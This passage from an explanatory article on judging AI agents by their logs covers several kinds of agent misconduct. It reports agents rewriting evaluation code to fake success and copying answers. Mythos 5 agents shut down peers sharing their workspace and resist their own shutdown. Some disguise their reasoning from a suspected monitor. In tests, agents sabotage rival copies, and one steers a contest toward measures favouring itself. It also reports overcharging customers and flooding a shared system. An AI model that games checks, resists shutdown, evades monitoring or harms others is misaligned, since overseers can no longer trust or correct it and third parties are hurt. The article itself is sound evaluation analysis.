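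- changed the code that was supposed to evaluate them, so that it reported success however they performed
- found the answers online instead of solving the problem
- refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount

Logs can also show that an agent is better than its score. Kirgis and colleagues found errors and ambiguities in the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Because of these flaws, the test understated by nearly 50 percent the best agents' ability to do the same task correctly five times in a row. The score also didn't reveal that the same agents made mistakes that could be catastrophic in a real airline.

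Failures can differ just as much. Kirgis and colleagues point out that one coding agent may fail because of a small typo and another because it deleted an entire branch of a project, yet both get the same mark. Similarly, two AI managers might each lose $1,000, one by ordering too much stock and the other by trying and failing to bankrupt a supplier.

They don't claim that reading logs is enough. The logs are long, and researchers often search them with other AI models, which can miss things. How much evidence an investigator needs also depends on the claim. One confirmed entry is enough to show that an AI deleted a database, so the main risk is overlooking it. Showing that one AI does this more often than another requires careful counting across many logs.

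Logs of an AI's actions can't measure the resulting losses to others. An entry may show that the AI bought the last stock of a material, but only the other firms' records can show which of them had to close. Investigators in California similarly needed both trading records and an estimate of the market-wide cost.

### Agents that shared a workspace

A score based on the number of correct answers would have missed the harm that Mythos 5 agents did to one another while working on maths problems Anthropic had given them. The software sometimes accidentally started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. According to the system card, many of the agents shut down others that shared these resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

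Anthropic observed this only once, while monitoring most of its internal use of the model, and describes the setup as "slightly broken". An owner can't estimate from one incident how often an AI manager would do something similar. The agents were solving maths problems, not running businesses, and Anthropic gives no indication that they were competing for rank. Sharing a scarce resource may have been enough to start the conflict, so an AI with no reason to outrank its neighbours may still harm them.

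The incident also shows a limit of relying on an AI's notes. Some of the agents wrongly believed that a filter was scanning their written reasoning and shutting them down, so they decided to disguise their wording. The computer's record of which program stopped another would not depend on that wording.

Anthropic later studied such conflicts deliberately. It assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It did 120 four-hour runs for each of several models. All the models began to sabotage the other copies' work. With Mythos 5, however, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked the others out. Someone who saw only the endings would think the agents had cooperated almost perfectly.

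These results show that agents can settle a dispute after doing damage, and the damage may last longer if the victim is a real firm that has run out of cash. They don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the three tasks were incompatible by design.

### What to fix before the AI takes charge

In several of these runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the dispute with a contest over which version of the software performed best. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. An AI manager could do the same if it helped choose how to judge its own work. The owner should choose the measures before handing over control, preferably with advice from someone who has no stake in the outcome.

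The owner can't rely on the developer's tests for this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that current evaluations fail to measure how AIs behave, or what they can do, when several interact.

One of the four most important measurements is **the results of the other spheres**. The owner should write down which rivals, suppliers and customers to follow, including some beyond the AI's reach, and start collecting their results before the AI starts work. Firms that close must stay on the list, because dropping them would hide the worst losses. If three of nine rivals go bankrupt and end the year at 0 while the other six end at 90, the average is 60 for all nine but 90 for the survivors. Rivals are unlikely to open their accounts to a competitor, but an independent auditor could collect the figures and report only averages.

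**Shared resources** need to be measured separately, because damage to them may show up early, as it can in the simulated fishing lake. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to send jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Whoever operates a shared resource should record its capacity, how much each AI tries to use, and how much useful work gets through, because each AI's own records might show only that it got less done than usual.

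The record of refused cases has to be complete. If the AI runs a lender, a separate system can number each application before the AI sees it, so gaps in the AI's records reveal missing applicants.

Finally, the owner should name **the reference manager** and record its performance before the change. In one set of CEO Arena runs, GPT-6 Astra appeared to help or harm its rivals depending on which reference manager was used, so an owner who chose one after seeing the results could report whichever effect they preferred.
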